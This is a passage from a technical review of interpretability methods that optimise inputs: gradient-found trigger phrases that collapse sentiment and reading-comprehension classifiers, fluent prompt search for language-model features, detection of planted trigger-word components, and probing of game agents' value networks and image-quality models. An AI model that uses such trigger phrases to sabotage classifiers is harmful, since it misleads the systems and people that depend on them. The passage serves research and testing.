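Later work supports this explanation. *MINIMAL* (2021) cites a finding that a classifier can reach 67 per cent on SNLI from the second sentence alone, though the task is meant to require both sentences. Its method needs no dataset because it optimises the example inputs as well as the added words. Words found using only second sentences worked as well as those found using pairs. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that a model relied less on such words after further training on data in which they occur equally often with every label.

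The search was much less successful at making classifiers predict "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers tend to predict this label when the two sentences share many words. A fixed phrase can't increase the overlap in every pair, so the search would miss such a bias however strong it was. It can find associations between particular words and a label, but not rules about how two parts of the input relate.

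For film reviews, the researchers banned obvious sentiment words such as "amazing". Their program then found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced it on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. These phrases show that words with no obvious sentiment can outweigh the review itself. The second phrase may also mean that the classifier associates comedies with praise, but the researchers' analysis of dataset associations did not cover sentiment.

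Word associations explained only some of the results. In another task, a model picked out the answer to a question from a paragraph, and the added phrase contained a false answer. Phrases built only from words that often occur near real answers did little better than adding the false answer alone. When the researchers cut each question down to "who", "when" or "where", the optimised phrases succeeded every time, compared with less than half the time for full questions. The model apparently selected an answer of the right type, such as a date, and made little use of the rest of the question.

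### Evolving a population of prompts

Gradient-ranked swaps usually produce gibberish when nothing restrains them. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty on text that a language model finds improbable. Their score for a text t of n tokens is

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λC(t),

where f is the activation and C is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. A cross-entropy of 3.7 means that the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 40. This was the average for 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of text, under Pythia-12B, the model they studied.

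Since no single λ suits every neuron, their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight at once:

1. Start with eight random 12-token texts, one for each value of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each text.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and calculate their true activation and cross-entropy.
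5. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ, and return to step 2.

The program runs for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the texts, which helps it escape from local peaks.

Two texts for one neuron illustrate the trade-off. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" produces an activation of 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled text ending in "example," produces an activation of 10.16, but its cross-entropy is 8.16. The garbled text scores higher only if λ is below about 0.6. A person who sees both texts can tell that the word "example" matters rather than the garbling.

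Thompson and colleagues studied this neuron most closely. It also responds to "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds strongly to combinations like "ie example, if", few of which would appear in ordinary text. The researchers suspect that the neuron adds up evidence for several separate phrases, which would explain why combining them raises its activation.

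The researchers compared EPO's texts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for short texts, EPO's activations were 1 to 1.5 higher. For random directions in the model's activations, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO when EPO was limited to texts with a cross-entropy below 6. EPO did better on these directions only when it could use text unlike anything in the dataset.

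Even the interpretation of the "example" neuron covers only activations above 5. Many unrelated texts activated it more weakly, as with the image units that people could predict only at the extremes. Another neuron was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, which came from words like "modules", list numbers such as "1:" and the word "depending".

### Readable text for a chosen feature

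In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two language models. They chose features that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

They also modified EPO, because changing one token at a time can leave it stuck. For instance, if a name consists of two tokens, replacing only one produces nonsense, even when replacing both would help. In one version, GPT-4o rewrites the current texts every 50 rounds. In the other, EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds the tokens with the highest activations are kept with a random selection of the rest, and a second language model fills in the gaps.

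On the Gemma features, EPO-Inpainting produced a higher activation than the top natural examples 97 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary EPO and only 17 per cent for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was given those examples and a written description of the feature. But these comparisons allowed any text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The researchers chose this range to match human writing, and people's fluency ratings closely followed cross-entropy. Text near the upper limit is hardly readable, though, because at 9 the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

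Some of EPO's texts corrected a wrong impression of what a feature responds to. The top natural examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature's published description misled GPT-4o, but EPO's texts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1".

In 2026, Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether fluency helps. Their method, ADAPT, builds starting texts by adding likely words one at a time, then mixes gradient-ranked swaps with swaps that are probable under the language model. It reached a higher activation than plain gradient-ranked swaps on 70 per cent of 486 features. Three people rated texts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match with the natural examples). Adding a fluency penalty to plain gradient-ranked swaps did not significantly change the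 ratings, but the ratings correlated with activation (0.645).

Nguyen and colleagues had found no such correlation for images. The results probably differ because text searches fail so often. A low activation may mean that the program never found the right words, in which case nobody could see the pattern. The raters also had a description and natural examples, so they were checking for a known pattern. Someone trying to discover the pattern from the text alone might benefit more from fluency.

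De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, replaced the separate search for each feature with a model trained to generate the texts. They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and gave it directions from the original model's activations. The copy generates several texts for each direction, the original model processes them, and training reinforces the texts whose activations most closely match it in direction. Once trained, the copy needs no further search, and its texts are about as fluent as ordinary ones.

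For directions taken from real text, the best of the writer's eight attempts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the target, compared with 0.57 for the best match in a 10-million-token corpus. EPO reached about 0.40, but on a smaller sample and while maximising a slightly different measure of similarity. On 512 sparse-autoencoder features, the writer's eight attempts activated 89 per cent of the features but beat the strongest corpus example on only about 30 per cent. Even 64 attempts failed to activate 6.5 per cent. Failures were far more common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables, than for topic features.

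The writer's texts also resembled one another. When a language model described features from these texts, its descriptions matched 38 per cent of new passages that activate the feature, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on corpus examples. The descriptions were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the best match but not variety. The diversity term addressed the same problem for images, but choosing a more varied set of the writer's texts did not close the gap.

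They also ran a test with known answers, adding small components to the model that each respond to a planted trigger word such as "violin". They then gave the writer the direction that detects the trigger. The trigger appeared in 69 per cent of the writer's texts, compared with 49 per cent for corpus search. Each direction can be followed in two opposite ways, and these figures count only the one that worked better. When both are counted, the writer's figure falls to 35 per cent. When the triggers were three-digit codes, they never appeared in the writer's texts.

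### Whether different runs agree

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron from different random starts. The highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs. Since the neuron's clear pattern appears only at activations above 5, a single run might not have revealed it. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation varied from 0 to 8.6.

Results still vary when runs start from the same text, because the program chooses swaps partly at random. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated the plain swap search from identical starts, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the top natural example's activation. Wallace and colleagues got more consistent scores from random restarts, which they took to mean that many different phrases work. Runs with similar scores may therefore have found different words. A text found in one run is an example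 of what activates the feature, and its absence from another run is little evidence against that.

### Whether readable text means what it seems to mean

A second set of tasks in ContextBench shows that a search can succeed for an unexpected reason. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The program had to rewrite one sentence to make the model more likely to choose "rash". It produced a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. Someone who saw only the higher score might have concluded that the new sentence made the plan seem reckless.

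That sentence was barely grammatical, but fluent text can mislead in the same way. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO simply inserted the target word. Elsewhere it added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm, which made "vulnerable" a more likely continuation than "secure". A reader can learn something about the model from these shortcuts, but only by noticing which word produces the effect. Thompson and colleagues' software helps by replacing each token in turn and measuring how far the activation falls.

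Another weakness of garbled text is that models process it differently from natural text. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that a small part of a model's activations is enough to distinguish them from natural text. This is similar to the result of the similarity check on InceptionV1. Fluency may therefore be useful even if it doesn't make a pattern easier to recognise, because it keeps the text closer to what the model normally processes.

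### Natural examples can mislead too

Real sentences avoid these problems, but their source can change what a neuron appears to respond to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and found this effect for neuron 221.

| Source | What the top sentences had in common |
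|---|---|
| Questions on Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They report an event and begin with a date |
| Novels | A character takes out an object |

Any one of these sources alone would have suggested a clear and specific meaning. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

They also compared neurons with random directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or were the ten that activated a neuron or direction most strongly. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random selections. A shared pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning, unless random directions show patterns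 less often in the same test. Cammarata and his critics disagree about whether neurons have single meanings.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. Some directions have a more general meaning. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30 per cent of the word–neuron pairs tested. Only about 1.6 per cent of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than would be expected by chance.

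The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. Optimised text offers another check because it doesn't depend on one corpus, but it does depend on the starting text and the fluency penalty. A more direct method is to write sentences that would activate the neuron under one explanation but not under another. For neuron 221, these could include questions about the meaning of a poem and dated news reports about a song. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automate this approach in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, using an AI agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them on targeted prompts. The agent's explanations were better than those a language model produced in a single attempt.

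## Value networks of game-playing agents

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a training program reinforces the ones that lead to reward. These agents often have two trained outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the value network, or critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current situation onwards. A value network is a learned evaluator because it takes a game screen or board position and returns a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for the training of language models, that a reward model scores what an AI system has done, while a value network predicts the reward still to come.

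### How a value network learns

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give the standard definition. The value of a situation s is

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, E is the average over the ways the game could continue under the agent's policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

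As the agent plays, the training program compares the value network's predictions with what happens next, so nobody has to label situations with correct values. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the chess program Leela Chess Zero plays against itself and its value network learns to predict each game's final result. Other programs train the network without waiting for the game to end. Their target for a prediction is R + γv(s′), where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the network's prediction for the next situation s′. Suppose the network predicts 0.80 for one screen and 0.90 for the next, with no reward in between and γ = 0.999. The target for the earlier screen is then about 0.90, so training raises that screen's prediction.

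The predictions are based on the agent's own policy, so a screen that a good player would find easy can have a low value if this agent usually fails there. Training corrects the predictions only for situations the agent reaches.

### Optimised images for a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take. The game generates a new layout for every level, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

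The network takes a single 64-by-64-pixel colour image and has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The last layer returns ten numbers, one for the value and nine for the possible actions, so the policy and the value share all the earlier layers. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

The researchers first tried gradient ascent from random noise, which had worked well on InceptionV1. The first-layer images were comparable to InceptionV1's, but the images for a deeper hidden layer were only "featureless clouds of color".

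The team included Olah and Cammarata, so inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain the poor images. They had also replaced max-pooling, a known source of gradient noise, with a smoother operation. The images did not noticeably improve when they tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colours, caricatures of real screens, or directions across several channels, or when they retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics.

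Hilton and colleagues think the reason is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. An agent can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels, because nothing else in the game contains that arrangement. This shortcut works on game screens, but gradient ascent searches among arbitrary images, where the shortcut's response is unpredictable. Consistent with this, *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) had reported that the first-layer filters of Atari-playing agents sometimes resembled edge detectors but were never as crisp as those of image classifiers, perhaps because the games are visually simpler than photographs.

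### Features built from game screens

Hilton and colleagues therefore used real game screens instead. They ran a few thousand through the network and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find patterns in the activations of the third convolutional layer. This method approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. For example, if three positions on a screen have activations of (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the patterns (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are enough. For each pattern, they displayed the patches of screen where it was strongest. Many showed a recognisable object, such as a coin or the edge of a box.

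A pattern can be strong without affecting the value, so the researchers also calculated how much each activation contributes to the value. A simple method is to multiply each activation by its gradient, but the resulting contributions may not add up to the value. Suppose the value is F = ab, with a = 1 and b = 2, so F is 2. The gradient is (2, 1), which gives contributions of 2 and 2, or 4 in total. The researchers instead multiplied each activation by its average gradient along the straight line from zero to the actual activations. In this example the average gradient is (1, 0.5), so the contributions are 1 and 1, which add up to 2.

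Applying the factorisation to these contributions gave clearer features, including buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. These features also explained some of the network's mistakes. At one point the predicted chance of success fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

To test whether the features were real, the researchers removed one from the network and watched the agent play. If v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces the activations a at each position with

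a − (a · v)v

before the next layer receives them. Each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
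| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and hardly affected anything else. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws, because removing a misinterpreted feature would be unlikely to cause such a specific failure. The edit for enemies moving left was less precise, since failures at enemies moving right also rose about eightfold. However, enemies can change direction, so some of these may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

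The last row shows that the feature is only part of how the network detects buzzsaws. Removing it caused about 39 per cent as many additional buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit did not raise this figure above about 50 per cent without harming other abilities.

These tests measured the agent's actions, so they don't show how the edits changed the predicted values. The researchers also didn't remove the coin feature, which is harder to interpret. They point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. To raise the value by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. When the coin is moved to a random place, their published agent generally runs past it to the end of the level, so the coin's positive contribution on ordinary levels was a poor guide to what the agent would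 pursue elsewhere.

### The diversity hypothesis

The clearest features were in the third convolutional layer, which detects objects. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, but it has only a few visual patterns and simple rules of movement, and the researchers found the layers before and after the third much harder to interpret. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually learn readable features for objects if and only if the arrangement of objects varied enough during training. It predicts the same for simpler visual patterns and for more abstract properties of the game.

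They argue that a network trained on too little variety can succeed by memorising, so it doesn't need general features, which are usually the only kind people can understand. They expect the "if" part to hold often but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

They tested the idea by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers separately judged eight features per agent. A feature counted as readable if it consistently focused on the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and two researchers.

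| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The share of features judged readable rose too much between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels to be explained by differences in judgement, since the ranges don't overlap. But for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53 per cent of the features readable and the other 9 per cent. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents got better at new levels while their features got no easier to read.

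Hilton and colleagues mention two flaws in the judging. The judges were not told the number of levels but could partly guess it, because an agent that has memorised its levels produces a smoothly rising value. They also stopped judging features once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it.

The way they scored the features is a more serious problem. They marked a feature down if it linked the value to background objects, as agents that have memorised levels do. Such a feature might be easy to recognise and still count as unreadable, so part of the relationship between readable features and success on new levels may come from how they defined readability. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already shown that agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels learn almost nothing general, so this half of the result was expected.

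The experiment supports a link between variety and readable features in one game, but it can't separate the effect of variety from that of performing well on new levels. It also displayed features as patches of real screens, so it doesn't show how much variety would be needed to make optimised images readable. The one direct attempt to do this, the version with random graphics, failed. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to handle it, and they call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

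### Searching among plausible screens

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the same difficulty with Atari games. Ordinary gradient ascent produced images that looked nothing like the game, even with blurring, random shifts and the other usual remedies. They kept optimising the input but changed which images the search could produce.

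A generator trained on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play turns a code of 100 numbers into a game screen. The search adjusts this code, as in the work on image priors. Most of the agents studied predict a separate value for each action. If those values are 1, 5 and 9, a search for danger lowers the 9, so that even the best action looks bad. A search for opportunity raises the 1, and a search for critical moments widens the gap of 8 between the highest and lowest values. A penalty keeps the code close to the distribution the generator learned from.

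A generator trained only to minimise average pixel error would have left out important details such as the ball in Pong, which covers so few pixels that losing it hardly affects the error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the pixels that most affect the agent's choice, and also trained the generator so that the agent responds to a reconstructed screen as it does to the real one. They tested the generator by letting agents play while seeing only its reconstructions.

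| Game | Score with real screens | Ordinary generator | Their generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

The reconstructions preserved what the agent needed in Pong and Atlantis. In Q*bert, the agent lost half its score when it played from reconstructions, so screens generated for that game are less reliable evidence about the agent.

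In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. The researchers searched for screens on which the agent gives a chosen action a high value. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed the oxygen nearly gone. Surfacing is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. When they watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation. The low oxygen may have come from the generator, since an agent that keeps running out of air supplies it with many such frames. That would still be consistent with the agent not having learned to surface, because the search would tend to leave the oxygen gauge unchanged if it didn't affect the agent's values.

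They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. Screens with a low predicted value showed other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

This confirmed the agent's flaw, but the generated screens alone would have been weak evidence for it. The generator had also been trained on the agent's driving among careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw an imminent collision, however low a value the agent would have predicted for one. Restricting the search to plausible screens can hide situations that were missing from training, which are often the dangerous ones. Of the generated screens, 73 per cent differed from the closest training frame in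 more than a fifth of their pixels, but these may only have been new arrangements of familiar objects rather than new kinds of situation.

### Why plausible inputs matter more for value networks

A value is a prediction about what will happen next. If a screen could never occur in the game, nothing follows it, so no measurement can show that the prediction is wrong. If the screen is plausible, researchers can let the agent play on from it, or find similar situations in real play, and compare the result with the prediction.

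Value predictions are also least reliable where the agent has no experience. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a value network predicted similar values for unfamiliar and familiar combinations of objects. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that an unrestricted search for good actions may exploit regions where the predicted value is unjustifiably high. An unrestricted search for a screen with a high predicted value can end up in similar regions.

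Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched among small changes to real Go positions instead of using a generator. They added one or two stones that did not affect who was winning, and checked this with a stronger program that looks further ahead. If that program gives a player a 70 per cent chance of winning before the change and 69 per cent after it, but the value network's estimate falls from 72 to 15 per cent, the network's estimate for the new position is wrong. The researchers used a similar test for bad moves. In 58 per cent of a set of games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, they could make the Go program KataGo choose a losing move by adding two stones, even when KataGo did some looking ahead. Amateur players examined a selection of these moves and agreed that 90 per cent were obviously inferior.

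### Reading value networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have rarely used optimised inputs on value networks since then. In recent work, they mostly edit real situations by hand or look for features in natural ones.

Naderi and colleagues studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent observes the game as a list of objects rather than pixels, so the researchers could add or remove one object and leave everything else unchanged. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6 per cent of 3,483 situations, the predicted value was higher with both a diamond and a pickaxe than with only one of them or neither.

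They conclude that the network has learned the rule, but a network that added one point for a diamond and one for a pickaxe would also pass this test. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. They did make this sort of comparison for water, and in 82 per cent of situations it added the most value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

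The predicted values also helped explain why the agent ended 69 per cent of its games by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the predicted value was negative in 72 per cent of cases. Most rewards in Crafter can be earned only once, and losing health reduces reward, but dying in lava carried no penalty. When the researchers added a penalty for death, the agent stopped walking into lava.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela Chess Zero's activations into sparse features and interpreted them from the positions that activate them most. They expected one feature to be active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8, on a scale where −0.8 marks a clearly bad position. When the feature was active, this description was right 89.9 per cent of the time, but the feature was active in only 41.6 per cent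 of the cases the description covers. Looking only at the positions that activate it most would not have revealed how often it is inactive in those cases.

Language models also contain signals that resemble value estimates. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small network to predict eventual reward from a model's activations, and used it to find neurons that track how well an answer is going. *The Value Axis* (2026) compared activations before and after a model worked out a hidden rule in a guessing game. Both papers used ordinary generated text rather than inputs optimised to raise the signal.

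The recent work most similar to Rupprecht and colleagues' method searches for failures directly. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the game to predict which starting conditions will make an agent fail, then runs the most promising ones in the real simulator. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looks for situations in which a learned model of an environment makes lasting errors, and accepts only situations that the environment itself can produce.

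## Models that score image quality

Image-quality models predict how good a picture will look to people, or how different two pictures will look. Full-reference models compare a damaged image with the undamaged original, while no-reference models score a single image. Aesthetic and preference scorers predict which pictures people will like, and many also use the text prompt that produced the picture.

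Optimised images are easier to check for a quality model than for a classifier's hidden unit. The model's scores should match human judgement, so if a search finds an image with an excellent score, researchers can ask people whether it looks excellent.

Researchers usually test a quality model by measuring how well its scores correlate with human ratings of a fixed set of images. For example, the LIVE database contains 29 photographs and 779 versions damaged by blur, noise, compression or transmission errors, with ratings from 20 to 25 people for each. But as Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, images can vary in so many ways that even millions of rated examples would leave most possibilities untested. They proposed using optimisation to find the images that best separate two models.

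### Making two models disagree

Maximum differentiation competition compares two models. A program starts with a distorted image and changes it to raise one model's score as far as possible while keeping the other model's score fixed. It then starts again and lowers the first model's score instead. People choose the better of the two resulting images. If they consistently choose the same one, the model with the fixed score is wrong, because it gave both images the same score. The program then swaps the models' roles.

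Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. One model of perceived contrast uses the difference in brightness between the square and the background. The other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the first picture has a background of 20 and a square of 40. The program finds these pairs:

| What stays fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Ratio |
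|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

If people see much more contrast in the first picture than in the second, the difference model fails.

For photographs, the program follows the gradient but removes the part that would alter the fixed score. If G₁ is the gradient of the fixed model and G₂ that of the other, the program moves in the direction

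G = G₂ − (G₂·G₁ / G₁·G₁) G₁.

For a two-pixel image with G₁ = (1, 1) and G₂ = (3, 1), removing the part of G₂ that lies along G₁ gives (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount raises the score for G₂ without changing the score for G₁. Most models aren't this simple, so the program makes a small correction after each step to restore the fixed score.

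Wang and Simoncelli compared mean squared error (the average squared difference between corresponding pixels) with SSIM, a model they had helped design that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Five people, including one of the authors, judged 200 pairs of images made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. They could not tell the images apart when there was little noise. At higher noise levels, they agreed much more often about pairs with equal squared error than about pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better.

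However, people saw clear differences between the images in the noisier pairs with equal SSIM, and they disagreed about which image was better. SSIM performed better partly because people had no shared ranking that could contradict it.

The method can show that a model is wrong, but failing to find a revealing pair is only weak evidence that the model is right, because the search may stop at a local peak. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) still uses this kind of search. With squared error held fixed, minimising several existing quality measures produced unnatural artefacts, while minimising the paper's new measure, learned without human ratings, did not.

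### The most and least visible changes

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), Berardino, Ballé and colleagues developed a way to test one model at a time. For a given photograph, they found the small changes that the model predicted people would notice most and least easily, then measured how large each change had to be before people noticed it.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's responses with respect to the pixels. A small change u to the image changes the responses by about Ju, which has squared length uᵀJᵀJu. If every response has the same amount of random noise, a larger change in the responses is easier to detect.

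Suppose there are two pixels and two responses, with J = diag(3, 1), so the first response changes three times as fast as the first pixel and the second changes as fast as the second pixel. Then JᵀJ = diag(9, 1). Changing the first pixel by 1 alters the responses by √9 = 3, and changing the second by 1 alters them by 1. The model therefore predicts that the smallest change people notice in the first pixel is a third as large as the smallest they notice in the second.

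The two pixel directions are eigenvectors of JᵀJ, directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and their eigenvalues are 9 and 1. In general, the predicted threshold for noticing a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ. The researchers call the changes with the largest and smallest eigenvalues eigen-distortions. If an eigenvalue were zero, a small change along its eigenvector would leave the responses unaltered, much as a model metamer does.

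For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, JᵀJ would have about 69 billion entries, too many to store. The program instead repeatedly multiplies a random image by the matrix. In the two-pixel case, (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), which is close to the most visible direction. To find the least visible one, the program first subtracts the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal. Multiplying by the resulting matrix, diag(0, −8), removes the first pixel's part.

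People saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one. Their threshold was the amount of distortion at which they were right 75 per cent of the time. A good model produces one distortion that people notice at very low levels and another that they notice only at high levels, so a higher ratio of the second threshold to the first indicates a better model.

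The first experiment used six photographs, ten people and VGG16, a deep network trained to classify objects. Its early layers predicted human sensitivity better than its later ones. People could often easily see the changes that the later layers predicted would be hardest to notice. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to ignore too much.

They then trained several models on the same database of human quality ratings and tested them with 19 people. Some were simple models of early vision, based on the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. These models include gain control, which divides each response by the nearby brightness or contrast, so the same change produces a smaller response in a bright or high-contrast area.

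| Model | Correlation with new ratings | Eigen-distortion test |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network | 0.86 | Weaker |
| VGG16, with layers weighted to fit the ratings | 0.84 | Weaker |
| Early vision, full model | 0.82 | Stronger |
| Early vision, one channel, both kinds of gain control | 0.83 | Stronger |
| Early vision, one channel, one kind of gain control | 0.74 | Stronger |

The last model was well behind the convolutional network on ratings but clearly ahead of it on eigen-distortions. All three early-vision models in the table also beat every layer of VGG16. The convolutional network had 436,908 adjustable parameters, and the full early-vision model had only 12. The researchers conclude that building in known properties of human vision helped the simple models make correct predictions about unfamiliar distortions.

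The test covers only two directions per photograph, so it can't separate models whose extremes are similar, as *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out. For example, diag(3, 2.9, 1) and diag(3, 1.1, 1) have the same most and least visible changes but differ greatly on the middle one. The paper's method looks for changes on which a set of models differs most.

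### Quality models as training targets

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested many more models, beginning with 17 on a task that should be easy. A program started with noise or a compressed photograph and changed it to minimise its distance from the original, as measured by the model. The final image always scored much better than the starting one, but for many models it looked worse.

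Many of these models discard information, so an image can have a near-perfect score without resembling the original. GMSD, for instance, measures how well edges match at each place and reports the standard deviation of those measurements, so a lower score is better. If the matches at four places are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the score is about 0.09. If all four are 0.5, the score is 0, the best possible, because the damage is the same everywhere.

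The researchers then used 11 quality models as training targets for networks that remove noise, sharpen blurred photographs, enlarge small images or compress images. Twenty-five people compared the results of the 44 networks in pairs, with the original alongside. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a quality model scored best on that model, so poor pictures indicated a poor target rather than failed training.

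The correlations in this table are with human ratings in two standard databases.

| Quality model | LIVE | TID2013 | Result when used as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.956 | 0.889 | Ringing (false ripples beside edges) |
| FSIM | 0.965 | 0.851 | Ringing |
| GMSD | 0.948 | 0.823 | Ringing and incorrect brightness |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.951 | 0.740 | White dots |
| DISTS | 0.954 | 0.830 | Among the best two on three tasks |
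| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.670 | Among the best two on three tasks |

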